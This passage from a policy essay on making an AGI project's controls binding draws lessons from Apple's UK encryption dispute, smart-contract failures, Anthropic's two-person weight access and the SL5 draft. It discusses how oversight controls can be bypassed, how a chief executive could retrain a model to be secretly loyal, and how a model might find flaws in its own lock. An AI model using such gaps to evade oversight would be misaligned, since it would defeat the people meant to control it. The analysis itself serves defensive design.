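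Apple responded by withdrawing the setting in Britain. New customers there can no longer turn it on, so Apple holds the keys to their photos, notes, device backups and seven other kinds of data. Apple said it could not switch ADP off for existing users, who would have to do so themselves within a set period to keep their iCloud accounts. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the news site MacRumors reported on 19 November 2026 that Apple had still not set a deadline. Neither Apple nor the government could undo existing users' encryption, but Apple could still refuse to provide their accounts.

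The withdrawal did not affect iCloud Keychain, which Apple says remains end-to-end encrypted in Britain. The episode therefore did not directly test the Cloud Key Vault, although the same law might one day be applied to it.

The legal dispute is unresolved. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the American director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, the Financial Times reported in October that the British government had issued a new order in September, this time aimed at British users. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, rejecting the argument that admitting this would harm national security. It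 has not published the notice's contents or ruled on whether the notice is lawful. The judgment, by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), says the parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

Apple questions whether the Act allows the government to regulate the security features a company offers at all. A government spokesperson quoted by Martin (2026) in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* said Apple had helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". If the tribunal accepts the government's position, Britain could prevent a company from offering such a lock.

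A government could keep such an order secret from an AGI project's partners. The British government refused for almost two years to confirm that the notice to Apple existed. According to Carmichael and colleagues, two members of the American Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the vice president and the attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress. Customers learned of the change because a setting disappeared from their phones. If a government secretly ordered an AGI project to run its next model outside the locked device, the partners might see no such sign. They would need regular proof of where the project was running its models, and something to withhold, such as chips or money, if the proof stopped.

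## Blockchain contracts that no one can change

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep identical copies of and update by common rules. A smart contract is a program stored on that ledger, which can hold money and pay it out when someone sends an instruction that meets its conditions. Anyone can read the program and watch it work, whereas outsiders cannot check which program Apple's vault runs. On Ethereum, the main blockchain for such programs, nobody can edit a contract's code once it is on the ledger. Its developers can still design it so that its behavior can change later, usually by having it look up its rules in a second contract that they can replace. If they include no way to change its behavior, the contract is immutable. Otherwise they can give the power to replace the second contract to the holders of a special token, who vote on each change, or to a group of signers,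 of whom perhaps three in five must agree.

All these kinds of contracts have held large sums of ether, Ethereum's currency, so thieves attack them constantly. Because the ledger is public, outsiders can usually reconstruct what went wrong.

### The DAO

The DAO, an investment fund without managers, opened on Ethereum in the spring of 2016. Investors exchanged ether for tokens and voted on which projects to support. The fund collected about 12 million ether, roughly a seventh of all ether at the time. Under its terms, the code took priority over any description of it. An investor who disagreed with the majority could "split" from the fund and take her share into a new one, called a child DAO.

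The split function mistakenly sent the ether before recording the withdrawal, and on Ethereum a payment can trigger a program belonging to the recipient. Suppose an investor has a balance of 10 ether. The fund pays her 10, but before it reduces her balance to zero, her program calls the split function again. Her recorded balance is still 10, so the fund pays her again, and this can repeat many times within one transaction.

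On 17 June 2016 someone used the mistake to take about 3.6 million ether. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, announced the theft the same day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016). He wrote that Ethereum itself was safe and that the thief could not withdraw the ether for about 27 days, because a new child DAO had to stay open to investors for that long. The delay gave people time to argue about what to do, though nobody had designed it as a defence against theft.

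Developers first proposed that the computers running Ethereum refuse any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its children. They dropped the idea after researchers found that it would let attackers clog the network cheaply. They then considered a "hard fork", a new version of Ethereum's software that would make a one-off exception to the rules and move the ether to a safe contract. In *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016), one of the lead developers wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single body could decide whether to fork. An online vote, weighted by how much ether each voter held, would determine whether one widely used program for running Ethereum adopted the fork by default. Users who disagreed could change the setting.

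The fork took place on 20 July. According to Buterin's *Hard Fork Completed* (2016), it moved about 12 million ether, including what volunteers had rescued from the fund by using the same flaw, and roughly 85% of miners followed it. Miners were the people whose computers added new entries to the ledger. Investors could then exchange every 100 tokens for one ether, but some never did. Almost ten years later, DL News reported that about 75,000 ether, by then worth more than $220 million, was still unclaimed and would fund work on Ethereum's security.

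Critics complained that some influential supporters of the fork had invested in The DAO and would get their money back, according to Fortune (2016). A minority continued to run the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the thief kept the ether. Fortune valued all of Ethereum Classic's currency at $119 million that September and cited a Bitcoin Magazine report that the thief still controlled about 5% of it.

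Most of the people who kept the ledger agreed to override The DAO's rules, without anyone editing its code. They had to do this in public, and those who objected could keep using the old version of the ledger, which is a substantial check on abuse. An AGI project's leaders would face no such check if they owned all the computers, because they could order their staff to install new software. The project could record its partners' approvals on a blockchain, but this would restrain nobody unless the chips could not run without that record.

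In his announcement, Buterin also advised contract authors not to put more than about $10 million into one contract until the community had more experience and better tools. He made an exception for systems whose value depended on agreement among people outside the ledger, since a community could fix those by consensus. An AGI project could similarly test a lock on a less capable model that it could accept losing before using the lock on its most valuable model.

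### Parity's library

In November 2017 a user destroyed a contract that hundreds of wallets needed to work. Parity Technologies had written the wallets, a popular multi-signature type that releases money only when several owners sign. Each wallet was a short contract that relied on the destroyed contract, a shared "library", for most of its instructions. In July thieves had exploited an earlier flaw to take $32 million in ether from such wallets, and Parity had put the corrected library on the ledger the next day.

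According to Parity's post-mortem, quoted in Naked Security's *Bug that deleted $300m could have been fixed months ago* (2017), the company had built the library from audited wallet code and changed as little as possible. This caution was sensible, but it left two commands in the library that only a wallet needed. One registered the wallet's owners, and the other destroyed the wallet when its owners retired it. The library had no owners, because nobody intended to use it as a wallet.

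On 6 November a user called devops199 registered as the library's owner and then destroyed it. This froze 513,774.16 ether in 587 wallets, worth about $170 million at that week's price. The owners still had their keys and could produce valid signatures, but their wallets passed every instruction to an address that no longer held a program. The user said it was an accident. Kosta Popov, whose company had about $1 million in a frozen wallet, thought the sequence of transactions looked deliberate.

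Parity had received a warning in August, when a contributor recommended a change to the code. The company took the recommendation for a "convenience enhancement" and left it for a later update. Parity could also have closed the gap without any new code by registering itself as the library's owner. But it could then have destroyed every customer's wallet, so customers would have had to trust Parity instead of hoping that no stranger noticed the command.

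Anyone could delete the library, even though nobody could change it. A designer who wants to freeze a device therefore has to check for ways to delete or disable it, as well as ways to edit its rules. For example, an AGI project might make its approval rules permanent but overlook a maintenance command that erases the approval server, or a supplier's licence that would stop the server working when it expires.

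The owners of the frozen ether have asked the Ethereum community for help several times. *EIP-867* (Phifer, Levy and Youngblom, 2018) suggested a standard format for requests to recover lost funds, without supporting any particular request. Ethereum's website now lists it as stagnant. In April 2018, EIP-999 proposed restoring a repaired version of the library. Bitcoinist reported that the proposal lost a poll, with 330 votes against, 300 in favour and 9 neutral. One of Parity's developers had suggested EIP-999, but the company said it had "no intention to split the Ethereum chain", according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Evolving Debate Over EIP-999*.

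A newer draft, *EIP-XXXX*, proposes a general rule to avoid the complaint that Ethereum would be making an exception for one company. Ethereum would restore any shared library that an unauthorised person had destroyed through a flaw in its access controls, if the wallets relying on it had no other remedy. In the main version, this would happen only if the owners of at least half of the affected ether consented and the owners of less than a tenth objected. Restoring the library would not move any ether. The draft's supporters want a decision soon because a planned change to how Ethereum stores data could lead to the deletion of dormant contracts, including the frozen wallets.

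One reader replied that developers would probably ignore the draft for fear of setting a precedent, and suggested searching by brute force for a way to place a new contract at the old library's address. There are 2¹⁶⁰ possible addresses, so a million processors each trying a billion combinations a second would need around 5 × 10²⁵ years on average. Without the community's help, the loss is irreversible in practice.

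The community rescued The DAO's investors within five weeks, but the Parity owners have been waiting since 2017. The DAO held a far larger share of all ether than the Parity wallets did, a thief was about to get some of it, and there was a deadline. The Parity case had no deadline for years, and a rescue looked like a favour to the people responsible because the largest loser was a foundation closely tied to Parity. *EIP-XXXX* is right that most of the affected owners had nothing to do with writing the library, but this argument did not win the earlier vote. An AGI project's partners would be unwise to rely on everyone agreeing to fix a frozen rule after it goes wrong. They could write conditions like the draft's into the device at the start, when nobody knows who will need them.

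### Compound's seven days

Compound is a lending service whose users deposit one digital currency and borrow another. It also gives them a token called COMP, whose holders vote on changes to the contracts. In 2021 every change took about seven days, including review, a vote and a wait before the change took effect. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* explains that the delay was meant to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through. It also let users who disliked a change withdraw their money first.

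Compound's Proposal 62 passed by 729,781 votes to 0 and took effect on 29 September 2021. It was meant to adjust how Compound distributed its COMP tokens, but a bug let some users claim far more than they were due. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, explained that nobody could stop the payments and that any change required the full seven-day process. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* reported that users had already claimed about 168,000 COMP, worth around $50 million.

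Leshner thought at most 280,000 COMP was at risk, because the contract making the payments held no more than that. But a reserve contract kept topping it up, and about 200,000 more COMP became available to claim while the community waited for the fix.

Within hours, volunteers submitted a first repair, Proposal 63, which would have switched off all COMP payments. Voters approved it by 1,045,810 to 162,221, but its author cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken other companies' services that collected COMP automatically. Tally, a newsletter about such votes, reported that some who voted against it cared more about keeping these services running than about the COMP still at risk. Proposal 64 fixed the bug without disrupting those services and took effect on 8 October, nine days after the faulty update.

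Leshner first threatened legal action against users who kept the money, then politely asked them to return it. Users returned about 163,000 COMP. According to Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021), about 200,000 COMP, worth roughly $60 million, was still missing in mid-October. Unlike Parity's customers, Compound's community could repair the fault. Compound lost only COMP from its own reserve, so lenders did not lose their deposits.

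Several community members reviewed the code for Proposal 62 before it passed unanimously, but the hundreds of thousands of votes for it added nothing to their review. An AGI project that collects approvals from nine governments may have the same problem if eight of them rely on the ninth to read the documents.

Tally discussed two ways to respond faster: a small group with emergency powers, and a quicker vote with a higher threshold. Either would also let an attacker act faster. A project can reduce this danger by separating the power to stop a system from the power to change it. If any two outside keyholders could pause an AGI project's model for a week, but changing the rules still took a vote and a long wait, someone who gained control of the pause could cause delay but could not seize the model. Pausing also has drawbacks, as the objections to Proposal 63 showed. A hospital or power company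 that depended on the model might suffer more from the pause than from the fault, so the pause should expire unless a larger group renews it.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a set of contracts that hide where money came from. A user deposits a fixed amount of ether into a pool that many other people also use. Later she withdraws the same amount to a new address, using a mathematical proof that shows she made one of the deposits but doesn't reveal which one. People use it to keep their finances private or to launder stolen funds.

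The developers at first kept the power to change the pools. In October 2019 they found a flaw that would have allowed anyone to forge a withdrawal, so they emptied the contract to protect the deposits and replaced it. They gave up control in May 2020. More than a thousand volunteers each contributed a secret random number to the final version of the proof system, so nobody could cheat it unless all of them had kept their numbers and conspired. The developers then assigned their administrative power to an address for which nobody has the key. Waiting until the service had run for several months gave them a better chance of finding serious mistakes while they could still fix them.

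#### Sanctions on a program

In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, partly because North Korean hackers had used it. The sanctions covered its website and ledger addresses, and prohibited Americans from dealing with it. Six users sued, according to Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024). The Treasury had relied on a 1977 law that lets the president block foreigners' property, and the users argued that an immutable contract was not property.

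The users lost in the district court, which accepted that the contracts were property. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* explains the court's reasoning that the token holders who governed Tornado Cash had an interest in the contracts because the contracts brought in revenue. The Fifth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, reversed this decision on 26 November. It held that the contracts were not property because an owner can keep others from using what they own, and nobody, including the people who had written the pools, could keep anyone from using them. The judges called the Treasury's concerns about money laundering "undeniably legitimate" but left it to Congress to update the law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

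The pools kept working throughout. For a time, many of the businesses that assembled Ethereum's blocks of transactions left out those from Tornado Cash, but others included them, so users mostly faced delays. A government could not have switched the pools off even if it had won the case.

An AGI project should not expect similar protection. BCLP notes that the ruling may not apply to projects that keep some control over their contracts. An AGI project would also need data centres, which are clearly property and which local police can enter. Cutting the power to a company's own server stops even a program that no one can change.

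#### The takeover of 2023

Holders of a token called TORN still controlled other parts of the project by vote, including its treasury and the software that directed users to the pools. In May 2023 an attacker submitted a proposal, claiming it worked like one the voters had already passed, and they approved it. After the vote, the attacker used a command hidden in the proposal's contract to destroy the contract, then put a different program at the same address. The voting system had recorded only the address, so it ran the new program as if the voters had approved it.

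The new program gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, against about 700,000 legitimate ones. The attacker could now pass any proposal, and took some of the TORN that voters had locked in the system. But the attacker had no control over the ether in the pools, because the voters had never had power over it. A few days later the attacker proposed handing control back, and the proposal passed.

This is good evidence that freezing a rule can protect it from whoever captures an organisation. The pools' depositors kept their money after a complete takeover, which no voting threshold could have guaranteed. The waiting period did not help the TORN holders, because they spent it reviewing a program that the attacker later replaced. They should have approved a fingerprint of the code, which would have changed when the attacker replaced the program. If outside keyholders in an AGI project approve "the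 evaluation script on server 4", the project's leaders could likewise edit the script afterwards.

#### The developers in court

Giving up control did not end the developers' legal responsibility. Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions* pointed out that the ruling on sanctions left prosecutors' powers over people largely intact. Dutch police had arrested one of the three main developers, Alexey Pertsev, in August 2022. In May 2024 a court convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months. The judges ruled that the pools' independence did not excuse him, because the developers had chosen to build them that way. Pertsev appealed, and the court released him under electronic monitoring in February 2025 while he prepared his case.

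The United States charged the other two, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, in August 2023. Prosecutors focused on what the developers still ran or profited from, such as the website most people used to reach the pools. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction.

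These cases give the founders of an AGI project a reason to hesitate before destroying their own access. A court may hold them responsible for what a device does after they have lost the power to stop it. Leaving an emergency stop with outsiders would reduce this risk without returning control to the founders.

### Bybit

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion on 21 February 2025, when hackers tricked its authorised signers into giving them control of a multi-signature wallet that held a secure reserve of ether. The signers believed they were moving ether from the reserve to a wallet for everyday use. They reviewed the transfer on a web page run by Safe, the company that supplied the wallet's software. The hackers had earlier broken into a Safe developer's computer and altered the page, so that it showed the transfer the signers expected while their signing devices received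 the instruction that handed over the wallet.

Three signers approved it, and the last was Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou. The hackers then took about 400,000 ether. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit borrowed enough to keep paying its customers but could not cancel the transfers.

Nobody had stolen a signer's key, and the contract worked as designed. All three signers relied on the same web page, so if the contract had required five signatures, the attacker could have deceived two more people in the same way. The signing devices were separate from the page and so could have exposed the trick, but they showed the instruction as a string of code that few people could interpret at a glance.

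A signature is a safeguard only if the signer can check what the instruction will do. The instruction must be simple enough to check, and each signer needs to check it using software from a different supplier on a different machine. ICANN's ceremonies come close to this when a Verisign employee reads out a fingerprint of the keys over the telephone, because a hacker who had altered the file would also have to deceive the people listening to the call.

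An AGI project's keyholders would have a harder time checking what they sign than Bybit's signers did. A well-designed device can display a transfer's amount and destination in a line or two, but a request to run or retrain a model refers to a large program, a data set and a version of the weights. A keyholder can confirm that the fingerprints of these files match those in the request, but this does not show whether the training data would make the model loyal to the chief executive. Someone independent of the project has to examine the material before anyone signs. If all the keyholders hire the same examiner, anyone who deceives or bribes that examiner gets all their signatures.

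Bybit's signers also had too much power. The same three people could approve a payment or replace the wallet's rules, using the same procedure and with immediate effect. If changing the rules had required more signers and a wait of several days, Bybit might have noticed the deception in time to cancel the change. The hackers could still have tricked the signers into sending an ordinary payment to the wrong address, but a limit on the size of each payment would have reduced the loss.

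### When AI systems look for the flaws

The Parity library was on the ledger, with its code public, for more than three months before someone destroyed it. Finding the kind of flaw that made this possible used to require a skilled person with time to spare. AI systems can now search for such flaws with little human effort, and no one can fix the ones they find in an immutable contract. *Prompt to Pwn* (2025), which tested whether language models could write working attacks on contracts, notes that even a small flaw in a contract stays open to attack indefinitely.

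*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 541 real attacks on nine blockchains. The agents work on copies of the ledger as it was before each attack, so they can try to steal the money without harming anyone. The best scores were 37.5% for detecting flaws, 43.7% for exploiting them and 23.4% for repairing them. On 200 of the cases, OpenAI's Codex agent with the GPT-5.5 model took a simulated $57.4 million, at a cost of $2.39 per case, or less than $500 in all.

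A human attacker had already found a flaw in each of these contracts, so the results do not show how often an agent would succeed against a contract believed to be sound. Some models' training data may also have included accounts of the attacks. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, raised this objection to an earlier test by OpenAI and two other companies, in which agents detected up to 45.6% of flaws and exploited 72.2% of a selected group. They concluded that agents reliably catch well-known kinds of mistake but cannot replace human auditors. Newer models have already surpassed those tested in both studies, so the scores are probably too low for the best current systems.

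For an immutable contract, the score for attacks matters more than the low score for repairs, because nobody can install a repair. Defenders can only move the money out before a thief does. Volunteers did this for part of The DAO's ether, but Parity's owners could not move their money.

Suppose each new generation of AI models has a 5% chance of finding a serious flaw that every earlier one missed, and a generation lasts six months. A program frozen for five years then has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of facing an attacker who can break it. The 5% is invented, and it may fall over time, because a short program that has survived many searches probably has fewer flaws left. By the time of Storm's trial, Tornado Cash's pools had gone five years without a known theft through their code, despite the large reward for finding a way in.

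Defenders can use the same AI systems to look for flaws in a program before they freeze it, and Peng and colleagues recommend them for a first check alongside human auditors. An AGI project would have unusually good tools for this. But it might also be the first to have a model that can find flaws in its own lock, and its leaders could keep those flaws secret. Its partners would therefore need their own access to similarly capable models, and the power to replace the lock's software once they learned of a flaw.

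## Two-person control of model weights at AI companies

Unlike an immutable contract, the systems that guard model weights at AI companies today have administrators who can change them. The main safeguard, similar to the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, requires an employee to get a colleague's approval before accessing the weights. Anthropic has described its version publicly since 2023.

### One request for access

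In *Frontier Model Security*, a post from July 2023, Anthropic called for "two-party control" of every system used to develop, train, host or run the most advanced models. Nobody would have permanent access to these systems. Employees would have to ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic noted that large technology companies already worked this way, and thought that much smaller AI companies could too.

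By May 2025 Anthropic had such a system for its own weights. It was part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against misuse and theft that the company first applied to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic described the system in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) and gave more detail in its February *Risk Report* (2026). Suppose an engineer needs to find out why a model's weights will not load on a new kind of chip. Her request would go roughly like this:

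1. She signs in with a physical security key, from a laptop that Anthropic manages and has approved for this purpose. If a thief tried the same thing from an outside network with her stolen credentials, the system would refuse.
2. She asks for access to the weights and gives a reason.
3. A second employee approves or refuses the request.
4. If the colleague approves, her access lasts for a limited period and then ends automatically. Anthropic does not give the length, but staff with special powers over its cloud systems have to sign in again every hour.
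5. A central system collects the security logs, and software searches them for unusual activity.

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The weights of a large model take up several terabytes, so a low enough limit would make them slow to steal. At 10 megabytes a second, for example, copying two terabytes would take about 2.3 days, giving security staff that long to notice the traffic and block it. In 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and said it expected to lower them over time.

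The colleague who approves a request does less than the second person in a nuclear weapons team, who has to stay and watch for mistakes. As Anthropic describes its system, the colleague approves only the start of a session, judging from a written reason whether the engineer needs access. Still, a thief who has taken over one employee's account must also deceive a second employee or take over that employee's account.

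### Who counts as an insider

ASL-3 is meant to stop activist hackers, criminal groups, corporate spies and "basic" insiders, who neither have nor can request access to the systems that process the weights. It does not cover "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it. This definition depends on access rather than skill, so it includes the engineer in the example, every colleague entitled to use the same procedure, and any chief executive who can request access.

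Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the company's change log (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic widened the exclusion in the same month that it activated ASL-3. It kept the wider version in its February 2026 report, explaining that protecting against such people would take more investment in security than it had yet made.

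The exclusion still applied in August, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's next report. Anthropic added that no leading AI developer could yet defend against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state hackers. It listed ten controls on access to the weights, including approval by a second person, but it withheld its caveats on six of them and did not say which, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two-person rule has exceptions.

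#### The dispute over cloud providers

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its commitment to strong protection against corporate espionage teams (Habryka, 2025, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*). Claude runs in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered it, such a team could get unlimited physical access to a machine holding the weights and copy them without much difficulty. He thought there was about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider this worth the risk within a year.

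Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions, but he would not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, said the attack was outside the policy's scope because he read "insiders" as including people at partner companies who had authorised access. Habryka answered that everyone he had asked took the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the commitment, while most readers would have expected it to exclude 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, but said he would push for clearer wording.

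Habryka inferred what the cloud companies could do from general knowledge of data centres, and Anthropic's reply is hard to check because its arrangements with them are confidential. The definition in the February 2026 report still does not mention cloud providers' staff. By Schelling's standard, Anthropic's commitment is weak because outsiders cannot tell whether the company has kept it. The dispute also shows that people other than a company's executives might get around its access system.

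### Using a model without its weights

In April 2026 someone outside Anthropic told the company that a few contractors were using its models without permission. The contractors worked for firms that label training data and had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a password that lets software send requests to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the flaw was open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block help with biological weapons.

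Anthropic ended the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took any weights, reached customers' data or broke into the company's main networks. In that sense the controls on the weights held, but the contractors didn't need the weights to use the model.

Anthropic discovered a larger failure on the same platforms that month. For eleven months, a setting intended for internal use had switched off the biological filters for about 50,000 contractors and stopped the system from recording what the filters would have caught. Anthropic searched the old conversations and found no clear misuse, but concluded that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It had missed the problem in its February report because it had not considered these platforms a risk. If a company can be wrong about its own safeguards for this long, even an honest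 published description of them gives partners limited assurance.

### Security Level 5

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels for AI companies by the attackers each level should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Level 2 should also stop opportunistic professional hackers. Level 3 adds criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. Level 4 adds the ordinary operations of leading state hacking agencies, and Level 5 (SL5) adds those agencies' top-priority operations. Anthropic's ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's Level 3, despite its name. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that the best current practice falls short of SL5, and that AI companies will probably not reach it before AI can automate AI research.

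A task force that began at the institute has drafted a standard for reaching SL5. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They want leading AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Contributors included the security chiefs of OpenAI and the data-centre company Fluidstack, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, though they do not necessarily endorse the whole draft.

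Under the draft, the weights would stay in an "enclave", a group of computers in a single building, inside a larger network with no connection to the internet. A physical limit on the enclave's outgoing data would prevent theft even if every other defence failed, and staff would have to carry larger transfers out on encrypted disks. The enclave would run only programs that the company had tested and cryptographically signed, so the engineer could not open a session and type commands. She would have to write a diagnostic program, submit it for review and wait for the result.

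Important operations on the weights would need authorisation from two people, at least one of them a "custodian" who had passed the most thorough of five levels of vetting. Two custodians would also have to be in the rooms that house the network at all times, escorting anyone with a lower clearance. This is closer to the nuclear two-person rule than a single click of approval is.

Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. They also acknowledge that today's AI chips lack protections the design needs, and that these chips cannot stop someone from combining several approved operations to extract data. For example, a reviewer might approve one program that copies part of the weights into a results file and another that sends results files out, because neither looks wrong on its own.

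The draft also lets companies enforce dual authorisation either by splitting a key between two people, so that neither can decrypt the weights alone, or through an approval procedure in software. The software method is much weaker protection against leadership capture, because it works only as long as nobody who controls the software changes it.

### Why these controls do not bind a chief executive

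Unlike a thief, a chief executive can misuse the model without getting its weights out of the building. Limits on outgoing data would barely affect him, because the model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. A 300-page plan is about a megabyte and could be sent out in a second at the lower of the two rates above. He may also not need approval for access to the weights, since he can send the model requests as the contractors did.

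To retrain a model to be secretly loyal to him, a company's leader would need access to the weights. That would require a colleague's approval and, under the SL5 draft, a signed program. But the approvers and the people who sign programs work for him. He can order them to approve, replace them if they refuse, or choose a security chief who will reorganise the process. The draft also makes the company's own chief security officer or a site security manager responsible for certifying that its buildings comply. Intelligence agencies have their own accrediting officials for this job.

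The employees who received such an order would still be witnesses to it. An engineer might refuse, resign or tell the board, and a chief executive who needed a dozen people's help would struggle to keep the plan secret. This deters such orders today, but the deterrent will weaken if AI systems replace these employees, as Davidson and colleagues expect.

Anthropic's chief executive cannot change the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) alone. Under the July 2026 version, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that also helps choose the directors. But the company may depart from the safeguards it has described as long as it tracks and reports any notable departure, generally in its next risk report. It publishes these reports every three to six months, so partners might not learn for months that it had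 suspended a control.

Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, the company dropped this commitment in February 2026 and turned some requirements, including RAND's Level 4, into recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place. Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. This is a serious argument, but a partner who had relied on the promise to pause had no way to enforce it.

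To address leadership capture, Anthropic's new recommendations for the industry include strong controls on what insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", can do with a developer's models. Anthropic thinks developers should have these controls once AI can replace a company's whole research staff at a competitive cost or has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. It thinks its own models might reach this point as soon as early 2027, but it will not commit unconditionally to following the industry recommendations.

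Anthropic promises to require a strong safety case, along the lines of these recommendations, if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This is sensible because a leader with no close rival would be especially dangerous. But Anthropic would decide for itself whether it had such a lead, and the promise would lapse once it stopped believing it did.

### What would bind a chief executive

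**Approvers outside the company.** At least one person whose approval the system requires must work outside the company. That person should hold a share of the key, or a signing key that the machines require, because a chief executive can ignore an outsider who only gives advice. Outsiders could not approve every request from engineers, but under an arrangement based on the SL5 rule on signed programs, they could review a program once and sign it for a particular model and period. The company could then run it for weeks without asking again.

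This would leave one large loophole, because the chief executive could still ask the approved program that answers users' requests for a plan to take over the company or the country. Outsiders would therefore have to check that the program applied the same limits to every user and kept records that no manager could delete. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of January 2027 for central records of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for worrying behaviour by people or models. Such records would restrain the chief executive only if someone he could not dismiss also received them.

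**Changes to the access system must also require outside approval.** If a chief executive needs an outsider's signature to use the weights but not to install new access software, he can install a version that doesn't require the signature. Outside approval must also cover the list of approvers, the chips' built-in software, administrators' recovery passwords and any emergency bypass. Anthropic already requires extra review for some changes to its security code, and employees must sign their changes cryptographically. It would need to have outsiders do some of these reviews and make its machines reject any change without an outsider's signature.

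Proving that no other copy of the weights exists is the hardest condition to meet, because no test can rule out a hidden copy. Anthropic's models run in many data centres belonging to three cloud companies. Copies also run on Amazon's classified networks for government users, and Anthropic stated in February 2026 that it did not monitor their use. A lock on the copy at headquarters would not affect any of these other copies.

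The most convincing evidence that no other copies exist would come from training the model inside a sealed enclave from the first day, with outsiders monitoring everything that left. The partners would then not have to search for old copies. They would still need to account for the project's large data centres, because a stolen copy is of limited use without computers to run it. In October 2026, Anthropic reported a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs came from a particular set of weights. Partners could use it to confirm that the approved model had produced the answers they were checking, but it would not detect a second copy running on machines they did not know about.

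Even together, these three conditions cover only models inside the enclave. As with Apple's vault, the leaders could train a successor elsewhere unless the rule also covered new training.

### The cost in speed and flexibility

Companies have been slow to adopt even the controls against theft, because those controls slow research. Under the SL5 draft, researchers whose work needs direct access to the weights could no longer experiment interactively, and companies might be unable to train one model across several distant sites. The draft limits the disruption by allowing most experiments to run outside the enclaves under looser rules. The monitoring and the division of training work that Davidson and colleagues recommend would also cause delays.

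In May 2026, Anthropic postponed a project on extreme security to work on more basic improvements, and doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype isolated environments and was running its usual work in them to measure the loss in productivity. The prototypes did not have equally strict physical security, but Anthropic planned to move some systems that run its models into isolated environments soon.

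Companies in a race worry about controls that slow their research because a rival could catch up. If a project is three months ahead and its controls slow its research by 10%, the rival catches up in 30 months, or in ten if the slowdown is 30%. A rule that applied to both companies would roughly preserve the lead, which supports Anthropic's case for industry-wide rules. But a project that has already promised its partners outside control should keep that promise even if its rivals face no such rule.

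Reversible controls also have the advantage that a company can correct them. Anthropic's early policies listed the specific controls each safety level required, and by February 2026 the company had found these lists "overly rigid". During the dispute with Habryka, Karnofsky similarly said it was hard to know in advance which detailed measures would make sense. If Anthropic had locked its first list in 2023, it would have been stuck with rules it came to consider unsuitable in less than three years. A project would do better to make the requirement for outside consent permanent and allow the detailed controls to be changed with that consent.

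## A proposal to divide an AGI project's weights among nine countries

A company can bind its chief executive only if he can neither dismiss nor command the keyholders. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, which also published the report on AI-enabled coups, outlines an AGI project with governments as keyholders. Nine countries would jointly own the project, and each would hold part of its encrypted weights. The author calls the proposal tentative, does not currently plan to research it further and describes the specifics as "almost certainly off-base", but they are concrete enough to check.

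### Intelsat for AGI

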